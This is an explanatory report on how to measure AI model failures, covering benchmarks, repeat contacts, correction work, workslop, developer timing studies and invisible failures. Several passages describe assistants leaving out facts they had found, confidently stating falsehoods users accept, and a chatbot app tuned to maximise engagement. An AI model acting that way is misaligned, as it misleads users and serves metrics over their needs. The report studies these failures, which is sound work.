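Huang and colleagues then examined why four high-scoring systems and six cheap ones lost points. The table shows the percentage of parts that lost points for each reason.

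| Reason | High-scoring systems | Cheap systems |
|---|---|---|
| Research was wrong, incomplete or badly supported | 29.5 | 32.5 |
| The agent missed an unstated need | 16.5 | 22.3 |
| The final files were faulty or poorly worked out | 11.3 | 21.4 |

Research problems were the largest group, but missed needs may be harder for a user to spot. In one task, a user who planned to buy a cabin near Asheville, North Carolina, and rent it to holidaymakers asked for a quick check of the market. GPT-6 Sol said the property must be legally eligible but did not check whether local rules allowed such rentals. If the rules prohibited them, even an excellent market report would be useless. The user might learn this from a lawyer months later and never go back to the assistant.

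In just over half of these cases in the high-scoring group, the agent had come across the missing point but left it out of the final work or made it hard to find. GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, had to find wages for machine learning engineers, using official figures for software developers as a substitute. It learned that those figures also include software testers but did not tell the user. More searching would not have helped, because the agent already had the information.

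Most of the high-scoring group's deductions were small, and 72% of the parts that fell short still got four out of five. It is also hard to settle who decides what someone needs, a difficulty Turner and colleagues found in health care. A buyer who had already checked the rental rules, for example, would not have needed the warning. But having several people agree on the needs before any agent starts work at least prevents a judge from inventing them afterwards to fit the answer.

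### When real people join in

Unlike simulated users, who follow instructions, real people may leave out an essential fact. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean, Payne and colleagues describe a randomised study in which 1,298 people in Britain worked through medical scenarios. They had to identify a condition that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models, and a control group used whatever sources they normally would.

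When the models worked alone, they identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group. Some users gave the model too little information, and others did not follow its correct suggestions. Neither the models' scores on medical exam questions nor trials with simulated patients predicted these results.

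The participants were not ill, and people with real symptoms might have more to say about them and more reason to listen. The three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) date from 2024, so the figures should not be applied to today's assistants. But *PersonaChatBench* suggests part of the problem remains. In its health tasks, 20 current models handled the same medical cases with different simulated patients. All 20 covered more of the necessary questions with an informed patient who volunteered details than with a private, hurried one who knew little about medicine.

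One of those models, GPT-6 Sol, scored 98.5% for meeting the needs that patients expressed but only 41% for covering the questions it should have asked, so a patient could be satisfied with a consultation and still need another.

### From a score to a repeat contact

None of these benchmarks tracks real customers after the conversation, so their scores can't show how many repeat contacts a ten-point improvement would prevent. The closest evidence is T-Tech's trial, where errors fell much more than repeat contacts did. This happened even though the assessors had judged real conversations, which should be a better guide to repeat contacts than a benchmark.

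How well a benchmark score predicts the need for more help also depends on the mix of problems. Suppose one assistant solves 95% of easy problems and 40% of hard ones, while another solves 90% and 80%. On a benchmark with equal numbers of each, the first scores 67.5% and the second 85%. If nine in ten of an operator's customers have easy problems, the first solves slightly more, 89.5% compared with 89%. The second might still be the better choice, because a customer with a hard problem may come back several times.

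Benchmarks do, however, have advantages over contact counts for choosing between assistants before release. Every model is given the same tasks, so a difference in scores cannot come from one model getting easier customers. An operator can test rare cases, such as a bereaved customer or a stolen account, without waiting for them to happen, and can repeat the test after every update. Because the right answers are known, a benchmark can also reveal mistakes that customers would not recognise. If Air Canada had asked its chatbot about claiming a bereavement fare after travel and compared the answer with its own policy, it could have found the error before Moffatt bought his tickets.

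An operator could make a benchmark more relevant by building it from past contacts, including those that led customers to come back. It would need to run each case several times, with simulated customers who forget details or ask for reasons, and have staff check both the answer and how the conversation ended. It could then randomly assign real customers to one of two tested assistants and see whether the one with the higher score also had fewer repeat contacts.

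## How much correction work do assistants leave to users and colleagues?

Counts of repeat contacts leave out the correction work that users and their colleagues do themselves. Nobody logs most of it, but conversation records, surveys and timed experiments each capture part of it.

### Asking again in the same chat

*CARE* (2026) examines a chat from 1 August 2026 in which a customer in Saudi Arabia asked a company's assistant about a refund. The assistant picked an order from the wrong merchant, and the customer corrected it. The assistant acknowledged that the customer meant a different order but then displayed a confirmation card for the wrong one, so the customer's correction work was wasted.

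Besides correcting an answer, users can rephrase the request, regenerate the answer, or start the same task in a new chat. Users who correct an answer say what is wrong with it, but regenerating shows only that they wanted another answer, perhaps out of curiosity. A new chat looks like a new task unless software links it to the earlier one.

Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, had an AI model classify 249,834 chats from Claude.ai, Anthropic's general-purpose assistant, in April and May 2026. They found friction, meaning anything that slowed the user's progress, in 49.7% of chats. In about half of the chats with friction, the user corrected the assistant or supplied something it lacked. In 22.3% the user reworded the request, and in 0.8% they started again. The last figure excludes users who started again in a new chat.

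Half of all chats had friction, but the model did not fail in all of them. The user alone caused the friction in 19.4% of these chats, usually by making a request that was too vague. The model alone caused it in 38.6%, and in the remaining 42% the user made a vague request and the model guessed wrong about what it meant. Friction could also help, for example when a user came to understand a bug by discussing it.

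Users seem to do better when they say what is wrong. When they corrected a factual error, 76.8% of chats ended productively, whereas when they reworded the request, about one in five ended unproductively. But users who can name an error may simply have easier problems. The classifications are also uncertain. Shao and colleagues tested each category on ten chats from another dataset, where the AI model at first agreed with human labels 56% of the time. They then rewrote its instructions until it classified those ten correctly, which is weak evidence of its accuracy on the other quarter of a million chats.

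### When is a second request a repeat?

Adobe Express, a design tool, lets users search a gallery of templates or chat with an assistant. *When Agentic Retrieval Fails Silently* (Liang, Agarwal and Cheruku, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the reformulation rate was 33.1% in the gallery and 44.4% in the chat. The higher rate does not necessarily mean the assistant did worse, because people who searched again in the gallery had usually not found what they wanted, while people in the chat were mostly adjusting a design they could see, with requests such as "make it bluer". Liang and colleagues infer this because few chat messages triggered a search, so the real split between failures and adjustments is unknown.

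To separate correction work from normal refinement, an evaluator can ask whether a competent assistant could have got the answer right from what the user had already said. If so, the user's new message is correction work. If the user has added a requirement or changed their mind, it is refinement. A repeated request asks for the same thing without adding anything new, after an answer that should have been enough.

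| Earlier request | Next message | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| A vegan pasta recipe | "This has cheese in it" | Correction |
| A pasta recipe | "Make it vegan" | Refinement |
| A one-page summary | "I need this on one page" | Repeated request |
| A name for a café | "Give me five more" | Refinement |

Another way to apply the test is to ask whether the complaint would hold for everyone who sent the same request. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) used an AI model to sort critical feedback from real conversations in this way. The model classified 47.9% of the feedback as applying to everyone and the rest as reflecting one user's wishes. A human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of these classifications. On this evidence, an evaluator who counted every critical follow-up as a failure would report about twice the true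 number of failures.

Some follow-up messages are hard to classify as corrections or preferences. One ChatGPT user asked for an Instagram bio for a shop selling Apple Watches and replied to the draft with "SHORTER". Instagram limits bios to 150 characters, so the user was correcting a mistake if the draft exceeded the limit and expressing a preference if it didn't. Follow-ups to vague requests are also hard to classify, because the assistant could have asked a question instead of guessing. These are best counted separately, since the remedy is different.

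*SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) uses a stricter rule, intended to help software judge when an assistant should pass a customer to a person. It counts a request as repeated only if the customer raises the same unresolved matter at least three times, and it ignores any message that adds a new condition, question or relevant fact. In one example, a customer asks for a refund for a blender that has not arrived, then asks again after seeing on the tracking page that someone signed for it. The second request doesn't count because the new fact changes the problem from a lost parcel to a disputed delivery. The customer's third request therefore brings the total to only two, and no handover is due.

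A threshold of three may suit decisions about handovers, but it is too high for measuring correction work, because a customer who has to ask twice has already lost time. The blender customer asked for the same refund three times, and an operator that wants to know how much effort its service requires of customers should record all three requests.

### How accurately can software find repeats?

The simplest detectors compare words. Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026), in *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, used one on more than 84,000 ChatGPT and Gemini conversations about money and health. It removes common words, then compares each message with every earlier one from the same user in three ways: how closely the text matches in sequence ($S_{\text{seq}}$), what share of all the distinct words appear in both messages ($J$), and what share of the shorter message's words appear in the longer one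 ($C$). The score is the highest of three numbers:

$$S = \max(S_{\text{seq}},\ J,\ 0.85\,C)$$

A message counts as a repeat if it scores at least 0.72. The detector checks each message against all earlier ones, so it can find a user who changes the subject and later returns to the same question. However, it can also flag a message that adds useful detail. If a user writes "Compare fixed and variable mortgage rates" and then resends the sentence with "for a $300,000 loan over 25 years" added, every word of the first message appears in the second, so $C$ is 1 and the score is at least 0.85. If the user's second message is instead "Should I lock in my home loan?", the two messages share no important words and the score is zero.

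An AI model can match differently worded requests that mean the same thing, but it makes other mistakes. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to sort the messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. GPT-4o classified 4.77% of user messages as repeats with nothing new and 26.51% as further attempts with feedback. The larger group includes both complaints about errors and ordinary refinements. Both groups miss some repeats, because substantially reworded requests counted as new.

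Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, marked which follow-up messages in 109 conversations contained feedback, then compared their labels with those of a small model, GPT-4o-mini. The model found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged did contain some. At those rates, in a log with 100 feedback messages, it would find 36 and wrongly flag about 23 others.

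Newer models do better on some versions of the task. Mazza and Levi tested several on 286 customer service dialogues. The models had to decide both whether the customer had repeated a request three times and whether the assistant had responded correctly. Accuracy ranged from 56%, barely better than guessing, to 95% for a stronger model with the task broken into smaller questions. Live chats may be messier than these benchmark dialogues.

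Dissatisfaction that users don't express is much harder to detect. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) used 107 ChatGPT conversations in which users had marked the answers that disappointed them. It tested how well those answers could be identified from the user's next message, such as "SHORTER". The measure was average precision, roughly the share of flagged messages that did follow a disappointing answer, averaged over stricter and looser settings. Guessing would score 17.8%, while GPT-5.1 scored about 26% and the best method 33%. The dataset is small, but the result suggests that many unhappy users follow up with an ordinary message.

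These error rates matter less if the evaluator uses the software to find chats worth reading, but a great deal if an operator reports the flagged share as its failure rate. People should then label a random sample of chats, including unflagged ones, and use the result to correct the reported rate.

### When every return counts as success

Many products measure how long people stay and whether they come back, and treat increases in either as improvements. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe this approach at Chai, an app whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters. They trained a program to predict which replies would keep users talking, then used its predictions to choose among several replies. Conversations became up to 70% longer, and the share of users who returned rose by more than 30%.

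Long conversations and return visits can be signs that a general-purpose assistant has failed, though they may be reasonable measures of success for an entertainment app. Suppose one person gets a working spreadsheet formula on the first attempt and leaves, while another asks four times, gives up, and tries again the next day. The second person would count as the more successful case on both measures, despite leaving the first day without a working formula.

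One of Chai's methods for labelling training data treated the last replies in a conversation as unengaging because the user had stopped writing soon afterwards. This would be a mistake for a spreadsheet assistant, since the last reply in a practical task is often the one that solved the problem. Chai also measured a retry rate, the share of replies that users regenerated at least once, and treated those replies as unsatisfactory. This is closer to a measure of correction work, although a reply regenerated five times counts the same as one regenerated once.

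*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) suggests that conversation length can be a misleading measure of correction work. The study covered 372 developers at Google who used a coding assistant. An AI model labelled the tone of each follow-up message, and its labels matched human ones 75% of the time. Conversations with a negative tone were the longest, averaging about ten turns, but positive ones also ran longer than neutral ones, at six turns compared with four.

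Whether developers kept using the assistant was only weakly related to their experience with it. Those whose messages were more positive in the first four weeks were slightly more likely to use it in the next four, but the correlation was 0.15, so tone accounted for about 2% of the variation in who returned. The assistant was built into the editor that the developers used for work, so even frustrated developers had a reason to keep trying it. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could not reliably measure experience either, because developers rated only 0.6% of turns.

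Product measures can also make an assistant look worse than it is. When an Adobe Express user exported a finished design after leaving the chat, the software recorded the export in a different session and counted the chat as abandoned. The share of chat sessions with a "meaningful action" ranged from 7.6% to 40.5%, depending on which actions Liang and colleagues counted as meaningful. For practical tasks, an operator needs to know whether the user got a usable result and how many attempts it took.

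### Work that colleagues have to repair

Conversation logs don't show what happens after the user copies the answer somewhere else. One researcher's manager put the researcher's findings into ChatGPT to produce tables and a discussion section. The results were wrong, the discussion was full of jargon, and the researcher felt "gaslit", but the chat itself may have looked like a success.

*AI-Generated “Workslop” Is Destroying Productivity* (Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues, 2025) uses the term “workslop” for AI-made work that looks finished but leaves the recipient to interpret or correct it.

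In August and September 2025, BetterUp Labs and Stanford University's Social Media Lab surveyed 1,150 full-time US desk workers online. BetterUp Labs is part of a company that sells coaching to employers. Respondents said whether they had received workslop, how long the latest problems took to resolve, and how much of the AI-generated work they sent to others was unhelpful, low effort or low quality.

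About 41% of respondents had received AI-generated workslop in the previous month, and each incident took an average of one hour and 56 minutes to sort out, according to The Next Web's *Harvard Business Review warns AI ‘workslop’ is rotting companies from the inside*. Respondents estimated that 15.4% of the work they received was workslop, as The Decoder's *AI-generated "workslop" is costing companies millions and hurting team morale, study finds* reported. Most of it came from peers, but some went from staff to managers or from managers to staff.

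The researchers used respondents' salaries and time estimates to put the cost of workslop at $186 a month. BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions* presents this as the cost per employee, and gives an annual cost of $9 million for a company with 10,000 staff. These figures are inconsistent, because $186 a month for each of 10,000 employees would come to $22.3 million a year. The total is about $9 million only if the $186 applies just to the 41% who received workslop, which makes the average across all staff about $76 a month.

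Even the lower figure depends on people's memory of how long a task took, and an annoying task may seem longer than it was. Recipients may also wrongly assume that AI produced a bad report. The survey doesn't estimate how much time people spent fixing empty memos before chatbots existed. It also leaves out the time senders saved, so $9 million is a gross cost, not a net loss. BetterUp has an interest in a large number because it sells its platform as a remedy.

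Senders' own admissions are harder to dismiss, since few people would invent them. A follow-up article, *Why People Create AI “Workslop”* (Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock, 2026), reports that 53% admitted to sending at least some AI-generated work that was unhelpful, low effort or low quality. One in ten said that at least half of the AI-generated work they sent was like this. Senders mostly blamed being overstretched, and 41% of employees said that their leaders had encouraged them to use AI without detailed instructions. Workslop therefore results partly from how managers introduce assistants, and a better model would not remove all of it.

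### Timing developers at work

Software development offers better evidence because researchers can time the work. In early 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced developers. The developers brought 246 real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI. When AI was allowed, most used the editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

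The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. Beforehand they had expected it to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster. People can therefore be wrong about whether AI saves or adds time, as well as about how much, which is a serious problem for any survey that asks them to estimate it, including the one on workslop.

Correcting the AI's output explains only part of the slowdown. Screen recordings suggested that the developers spent about 9% of their time on AI-allowed tasks reviewing and cleaning up that output. If a task took 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, that is about 11 minutes, and removing all of this work would still leave the task about eight minutes slower than without AI. The developers also spent time writing prompts and waiting for answers, and they knew their projects so well that the AI helped them less.

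The tools have since improved a great deal, and METR's later results suggest a speedup rather than a slowdown. In February 2026, METR reported on a second experiment, begun in August 2025, with 57 developers. Developers from the original trial finished tasks an estimated 18% faster with AI, and newly recruited developers 4% faster. Both estimates had wide margins of error that included no effect.

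METR considered the new figures unreliable and thought the true gains were probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and these were probably the tasks where AI helped most. The 2025 trial is still good evidence that people misjudge their own time, but it should not be used to estimate how today's assistants affect developers' speed.

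### Code that passes its tests

A developer's own time is also an incomplete measure of correction work, because someone else usually reviews the code. In August 2025, METR gave 18 real programming tasks to an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's code passed the projects' automated tests in 38% of cases, but none of it was ready to use. It often lacked documentation or adequate tests, or was badly formatted. METR estimated that the passing code would need another 20 to 30 minutes of work on average, about a third of the time an experienced developer would need for the whole task.

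In a larger study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026), METR asked four maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, to review 296 pieces of AI-written code. They would have rejected roughly half of the code that passed the automated tests. This estimate allows for inconsistency in their reviews. When they reviewed human-written code that their projects had already accepted, they approved only 68% of it.

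Rejected work may still have been useful. The AI agents had no chance to revise their code in response to comments, as human developers normally do. The agents also dated from mid-2024 to late 2025. But an organisation that treated code as finished once it passed the tests would have missed the maintainers' time and most of the repairs they wanted.

More code also means more reviewing, even if each piece is good. For *The AI Productivity Paradox* (2025), Faros AI, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, analysed data from more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily completed 21% more tasks and merged 98% more code changes, but the time taken to review a change rose by 91%. The study was observational, and teams that adopt AI quickly may differ in other ways. The longer reviews could reflect worse code, larger changes or a queue, so not all the extra time can be counted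 as correction work.

### Checking and correcting

Some of the time people spend on an assistant's output is a normal part of delegating work. A manager reads a new employee's letter before it goes to a client, and programmers reviewed one another's code long before AI wrote code. The manager's time isn't wasted even if the letter needs no changes.

It is useful to distinguish correction, which would have been unnecessary if the output had been right, from checking. Comparing a contract summary with the contract is checking. Correction includes rewriting a clause that the assistant got wrong, searching the rest of the summary for similar errors, and rereading it after the repair. METR's 9% combines checking and correction, as do most figures on review time.

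One weakness of this boundary is that an unreliable assistant makes people check more, even when its work is correct. If a lawyer spends 10 minutes checking a colleague's summary and 40 minutes checking an assistant's, the extra 30 minutes are due to the assistant's unreliability, although no particular error caused them. An organisation can estimate this extra time by comparing how long people spend checking the assistant's work with how long they spend checking similar work from competent colleagues.

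People also check more when more is at stake. Shao and colleagues found that users took the answer unchanged in 21% of chats about trivial, private tasks, compared with 13% of those about high-stakes matters such as contracts. The typical high-stakes chat was almost twice as long, at 12.4 turns compared with 6.5. Careful users should behave this way, and a company that tried to shorten those chats might save minutes but cause expensive mistakes. Conversation length is therefore a poor measure of failure, since a long chat may simply reflect careful checking.

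### Does the time add up?

To find out whether an assistant saves time overall, an organisation has to take the time a task requires without it and subtract the time spent drafting with it, checking, and repairing, including repairs by other people. In the invented example below, an employee writes a memo alone, with AI and careful checking, or with AI in a hurry. A faulty memo takes up 116 minutes of a colleague's time, the average in the workslop survey. One in 20 memos is faulty when the employee writes alone or checks carefully, and half are faulty when the employee hurries.

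| Minutes per memo | Without AI | AI, checked | AI, hurried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | 55 | 10 | 10 |
| Checking by the writer | 5 | 15 | 2 |
| Repair by the writer | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| **Writer's total** | **60** | **30** | **12** |
| Average repair by a colleague | 6 | 6 | 58 |
| **Everyone's total** | **66** | **36** | **70** |

A writer who hurries saves 48 minutes, compared with 30 for one who checks the memo. Checking takes 13 more minutes and repairs take five, but together they save a colleague an average of 52 minutes. The organisation therefore saves 30 minutes if the writer checks the memo, but loses four otherwise. If the writer's manager measures only how quickly memos appear, the writer has an incentive to hurry.

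The result depends heavily on the error rate. The hurried memo breaks even when about 47% of memos are faulty, and at 20% it would save more time than the checked one. Checking everything thoroughly is therefore not always best, especially for work that matters little. The calculation also counts everyone's time equally, although a senior reviewer's hour may cost several times as much as the writer's.

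The same arithmetic works with METR's 18 programming tasks. If a developer repairs the 38% of the agent's code that passes the tests, in a third of the usual time, and writes the rest from scratch, the average task takes about 75% of the usual time, not counting time spent running the agent and inspecting its failures. Even a model that never produced finished code could have saved time if its users could quickly tell which results were worth repairing.

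In ordinary work, too, the support agents studied by Brynjolfsson and colleagues resolved 15% more problems per hour with an assistant, even counting the time they spent reading, editing and rejecting its suggestions. The figure doesn't include any time that customers or other staff later spent fixing problems. To measure that time too, an organisation could randomly allow AI on some tasks and not on others, then record the time everyone spends on each task until someone accepts the work, and for some weeks afterwards.

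## Which failures produce no repeat contact?

Repeat contacts, escalations and correction work happen only when someone reacts to a failure. After a silent failure, the user doesn't complain, correct the assistant or return. So an operator's repeat rate can fall because its assistant improved or because more users gave up.

### A lower repeat rate and more unsolved problems

Let $f$ be the chance that a contact fails to solve the user's problem, and $r$ the chance that the user returns after a failure. Assume that both stay the same at every attempt and that users return only after failures. A contact then leads to another with probability $fr$, which is the repeat rate. Every issue begins with one contact, a share $fr$ of issues lead to a second, $(fr)^2$ lead to a third, and so on. The average number of contacts per issue is

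$$1 + fr + (fr)^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-fr}$$

At each contact, the chance that the assistant fails and the user gives up is $f(1-r)$. Multiplying this by the number of contacts per issue gives the share of issues that users abandon unsolved:

$$\frac{f(1-r)}{1-fr}$$

Suppose a bank replaces its assistant with one that fails more often and is also more tiresome to use, so fewer people try again.

| | Old assistant | New assistant |
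|---|---|---|
| Contacts that fail ($f$) | 40% | 50% |
| Failed users who return ($r$) | 50% | 30% |
| Repeat rate | 20% | 15% |
| Contacts per 1,000 issues | 1,250 | 1,176 |
| Issues abandoned unsolved | 25% | 41% |

The repeat rate falls by a quarter and the bank handles 6% fewer contacts, but 412 in every 1,000 customers now leave without a solution, up from 250. A manager who watched only the repeat rate would think the new assistant was better.

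A repeat rate of 20% is compatible with any level of abandonment. It could mean that one contact in five fails and every failed user returns, so nobody gives up, or that every contact fails and only one user in five returns each time, so everyone eventually gives up.

People who plan call-centre staffing have had little reason to separate $f$ from $r$. *Fluid Approximation of a Call Center Model with Redials and Reconnects* (Ding, Remerova and colleagues, 2013) gives each caller who has spoken to an agent a single probability $q$ of calling again. If we ignore callers who hang up in the queue, these repeat calls multiply the workload by $1/(1-q)$, which is the formula above with $q$ in place of $fr$. Managers don't have to separate $q$ into $f$ and $r$ to decide how many agents to hire, but they do to find out whether callers got help.

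### Separating failure from persistence

The simplest extra data come from checking contacts that led to no repeat. Suppose an assistant has 10,000 contacts, of which 2,000 lead to another. The other 8,000 are each the last contact about an issue. Staff check a random 400 of these and find that 100, or 25%, left the problem unsolved, which suggests about 2,000 abandoned issues among the 8,000. Adding the 2,000 failures that led to a repeat gives about 4,000 failures in 10,000 contacts, so $f$ is about 40% and $r$ is about 50%.

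This method also works when $f$ and $r$ vary, because every issue still has exactly one last contact. Both surely do vary, since an assistant may never solve certain problems and a user may give up after the second attempt. With a sample of 400, the estimate of abandonment has a margin of error of about four percentage points. Staff should also check some of the repeats, since not every repeat follows a failure.

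An operator can measure $r$ directly when the failure itself appears in the records. *Graph-based Modeling and Simulation of Emergency Services Communication Systems* (2024) uses an estimate that 85% of callers redial immediately when their emergency call drops because every line is busy, and notes that call data identifying each caller could give a local figure. The same approach would not work for most of an assistant's failures, because no system automatically logs a wrong answer the way a phone system logs a dropped call.

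People are also less persistent with a tax office than with an ambulance service. In summer 2023 CIOT, the professional body for British tax advisers, asked 760 people what they did when they could not get through to HMRC. They could choose several answers. 79% said they would try again later, 54% said they would write, and about one in five said they would give up.

### The 79% figure

*Invisible failures in human-AI interactions*, by Christopher Potts and Moritz Sudhof, is the largest study of users' silence after an assistant fails. It covers 100,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations from WildChat, held between April 2023 and May 2024. AI models classified 62,557 of them as containing a failure. The user gave no sign of a problem in 79% of these, reacted to the problem in 12%, and noticed one problem but missed another in the remaining 9%.

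The three most common types of invisible failure each outnumbered all the visible failures combined. In the most common, which Potts and Sudhof call the "walkaway", the user stops writing without having met their goal. In a "silent mismatch", the assistant gives a plausible answer to a question the user did not ask. In a "confidence trap", it confidently states something false and the user accepts it. Rarer types include conversations that repeat themselves without progress and ones in which the assistant contradicts itself.

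To classify the conversations, three AI models first tagged each one with up to 63 signals, such as a factual error or a correction by the user. Claude Opus 4.6 then decided whether there had been a failure, and of what type, from a short report of those tags without reading the conversation. To test Claude's decisions, Potts and Sudhof had GPT-5.4 do the same task on 10,000 conversations. The two models agreed on 94% of the failure labels, with a kappa of 0.84. Kappa adjusts for chance agreement, and 1 is perfect.

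Both models worked from the same report of tags, which makes their agreement less impressive. When they read the conversations themselves, kappa fell to 0.62, and they agreed on whether a conversation was a walkaway only 49% of the time. Two models can also agree and both be wrong. Potts and Sudhof each read 100 conversations when they devised the types, but the accuracy figures compare one model's labels with another's, not with a person's.

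The 79% also depends on how the chats were divided. In 63% of the conversations, the user sent only one message and so had no opportunity to react. Among longer conversations, 50% of failures were invisible. Potts and Sudhof argue that one-message chats do not account for most of the invisible failures, but if every failure in such a chat is invisible, their figures imply that these chats contained between half and three-quarters of them. They also treated each chat separately, so a failure would count as invisible if the user closed the chat and asked again in another, even though an operator with linked records would see a repeat contact.

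### Newer models

The answers in WildChat came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so Potts and Sudhof took 2,000 of the one-message chats and had four newer models answer the same requests: OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, which they take as a sign that the problem will continue with newer models.

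The fall in failures is believable, even though Opus 4.6 judged some of its own answers. The finding about invisibility is much weaker, because the users who asked the questions never saw the new answers and so could not object to them. The test gives some idea of what kinds of mistake remain, and the three most common types were the same as before. Learning whether people notice newer models' mistakes more or less often would require new conversations with real users.

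### Is an abrupt ending a failure?

Someone who asks for the boiling point of ethanol, reads the answer and closes the window behaves just like someone who reads a useless answer and gives up. Only the second can count as a walkaway, because the definition requires that the last answer did not fully meet the user's need. But someone has to judge that need from the text, and the two models' 49% agreement suggests that this is hard.

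People also find it hard to judge whether an assistant has completed a user's task. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, compared WildChat with conversations from Microsoft's Bing Copilot. When two people made this judgment, they agreed in 62% of cases, with a kappa of only 0.25. In WildChat, many of the chats that an AI model had labelled "incomplete" contained no definite task, such as those where the user wrote only "Hi". Hicke and Tomlinson also found that WildChat has unusually many heavy users and automated requests, so the 79% may not hold for the general public.

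Search engines have had this problem for longer, because a person who leaves a results page without clicking may have found the answer on it. In *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), trained judges at Microsoft watched recordings of whole search sessions. They considered 53.2% of the 1,895 searches that ended without a click successful, and 6.5% of the searches with a click unsuccessful. Neither figure is a general rate, because difficult sessions were overrepresented in the sample and the judges inferred success from behaviour without asking the searchers.

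Software can do somewhat better by using more details of the person's behavior. On Hwang and colleagues' sample, an earlier rule for separating good from bad endings scored 45%, against 50% for guessing. Their own model scored 68% by combining time on the page, scrolling and whether the person reworded the search in a way that suggested a struggle. A chat operator has similar clues, but at that accuracy the operator would still need people to read the chats.

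### Four routes to silence

The first kind is a wrong answer that the user believes. For example, an assistant might tell a taxpayer that income from a weekend job need not go on a tax return. The taxpayer follows the advice and receives a penalty notice two years later. Any call about the penalty would look like a new issue. Users are more likely to notice an error when using the answer exposes it. In the WildChat sample, visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where bad code often fails to run.

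Other users know they have a problem and give up. In a 2024 survey by the FCA, Britain's financial regulator, only 13% of people who had a problem with their mortgage complained about it, compared with 24% for everyday bank accounts and 33% for insurance. The most common reason for not complaining about a mortgage or an insurance policy was that "nothing would happen". For everyday accounts, 43% said the matter was too trivial or not worth the trouble, so some unreported problems did customers little harm.

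Some of these people may have made contact without complaining, for example by ringing to ask for help. The same caution applies to health care. Healthwatch England's *A pain to complain* (2025) reports that 56% of people who had received poor NHS care in the past year took no action, and fewer than one in ten made a formal complaint. According to an article in HSJ, a health management magazine, the share complaining formally was 39% in 2014. The two surveys are probably not comparable. If both percentages were right, $r$ would have fallen sharply, and because the number of complaints has risen in recent years, the number of people receiving poor care would have to have more than quadrupled.

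Customers can also take their business, or just their question, elsewhere. Gartner (2026), a research firm, surveyed 3,566 customers and found that only 27% would be willing to try a chatbot again after a bad experience. What people say they would do is weaker evidence than what they did, and many of the other 73% would presumably phone instead. For their most recent service problem, 7% had used a company's chatbot, and about three times as many had used an outside AI tool. If a company's assistant fails to explain how to cancel a subscription and the customer then asks ChatGPT, the company has no record of the second attempt.

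How often dissatisfied customers switch provider instead of making contact again depends on the market. In the FCA's survey, 61% of people with motor insurance had changed provider in the past three years, compared with 6% of those with an everyday bank account. Most motor customers probably switched for a better price, but an unhappy one can also leave easily at renewal. Switching can't explain a lack of repeat contact with a tax office, because taxpayers can't choose another one.

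Finally, people may take the problem to other organisations. Seddon argued in 2009 that HMRC's failures were sending people to councils, social landlords, charities, legal services and the courts. He put the cost at billions of pounds, but gave no calculation. The mechanism is plausible. If a tax office wrongly stops a family's payments and its phone agent cannot explain why, the family may fall behind with the rent and go to an advice charity. The landlord then has to chase the arrears and the charity has to handle the case, while the tax office's repeat contact rate stays low.

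Some of the displaced work goes to tax advisers, who told CIOT that they were billing clients for the time they spent chasing HMRC. This is a cost of the failure for the taxpayer, but it would appear as income in the adviser's accounts. CIOT also worried that taxpayers who gave up might end up breaking the rules, and that HMRC would then have to take enforcement action later.

### Who gives up?

Inexperienced AI users seem the least likely to object to failures. In *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used AI models to classify about 27,000 WildChat conversations by the user's skill with AI and by whether the conversation contained a failure. After removing two large batches of unusual chats, they found failures in 64% of conversations with the most skilled users and 24% of those with the least skilled, who mostly made easier requests. The two groups also differed greatly in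 the share of these failures they showed signs of noticing.

| Per 100 conversations | Least skilled | Most skilled |
|---|---|---|
| Any failure | 24 | 64 |
| Visible failure only | 3 | 38 |
| Invisible failure only | 21 | 14 |

An operator that counted only visible failures would conclude that its assistant served skilled users about 13 times worse. Improving the assistant for the people who objected would then neglect the group with more invisible failures. The walkaway was also most strongly associated with the least skilled group.

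Part of this result is true by definition. The AI model rated users' skill from the same conversations and counted pushing back against the assistant as a sign of skill, but pushing back also makes a failure visible. Skill still predicted visibility after Potts and Sudhof controlled for the length and difficulty of the conversation, but these controls do not remove the overlap between the two measures. Testing each user's skill separately would remove it.

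Evidence from outside AI suggests that people with less power or less practice give up sooner. In CIOT's survey, nearly one in three taxpayers said they would give up on reaching HMRC, compared with one in five of all respondents, most of whom were professional advisers who are paid to keep trying. Only 98 taxpayers took part and all the respondents were volunteers, so the exact shares are unreliable.

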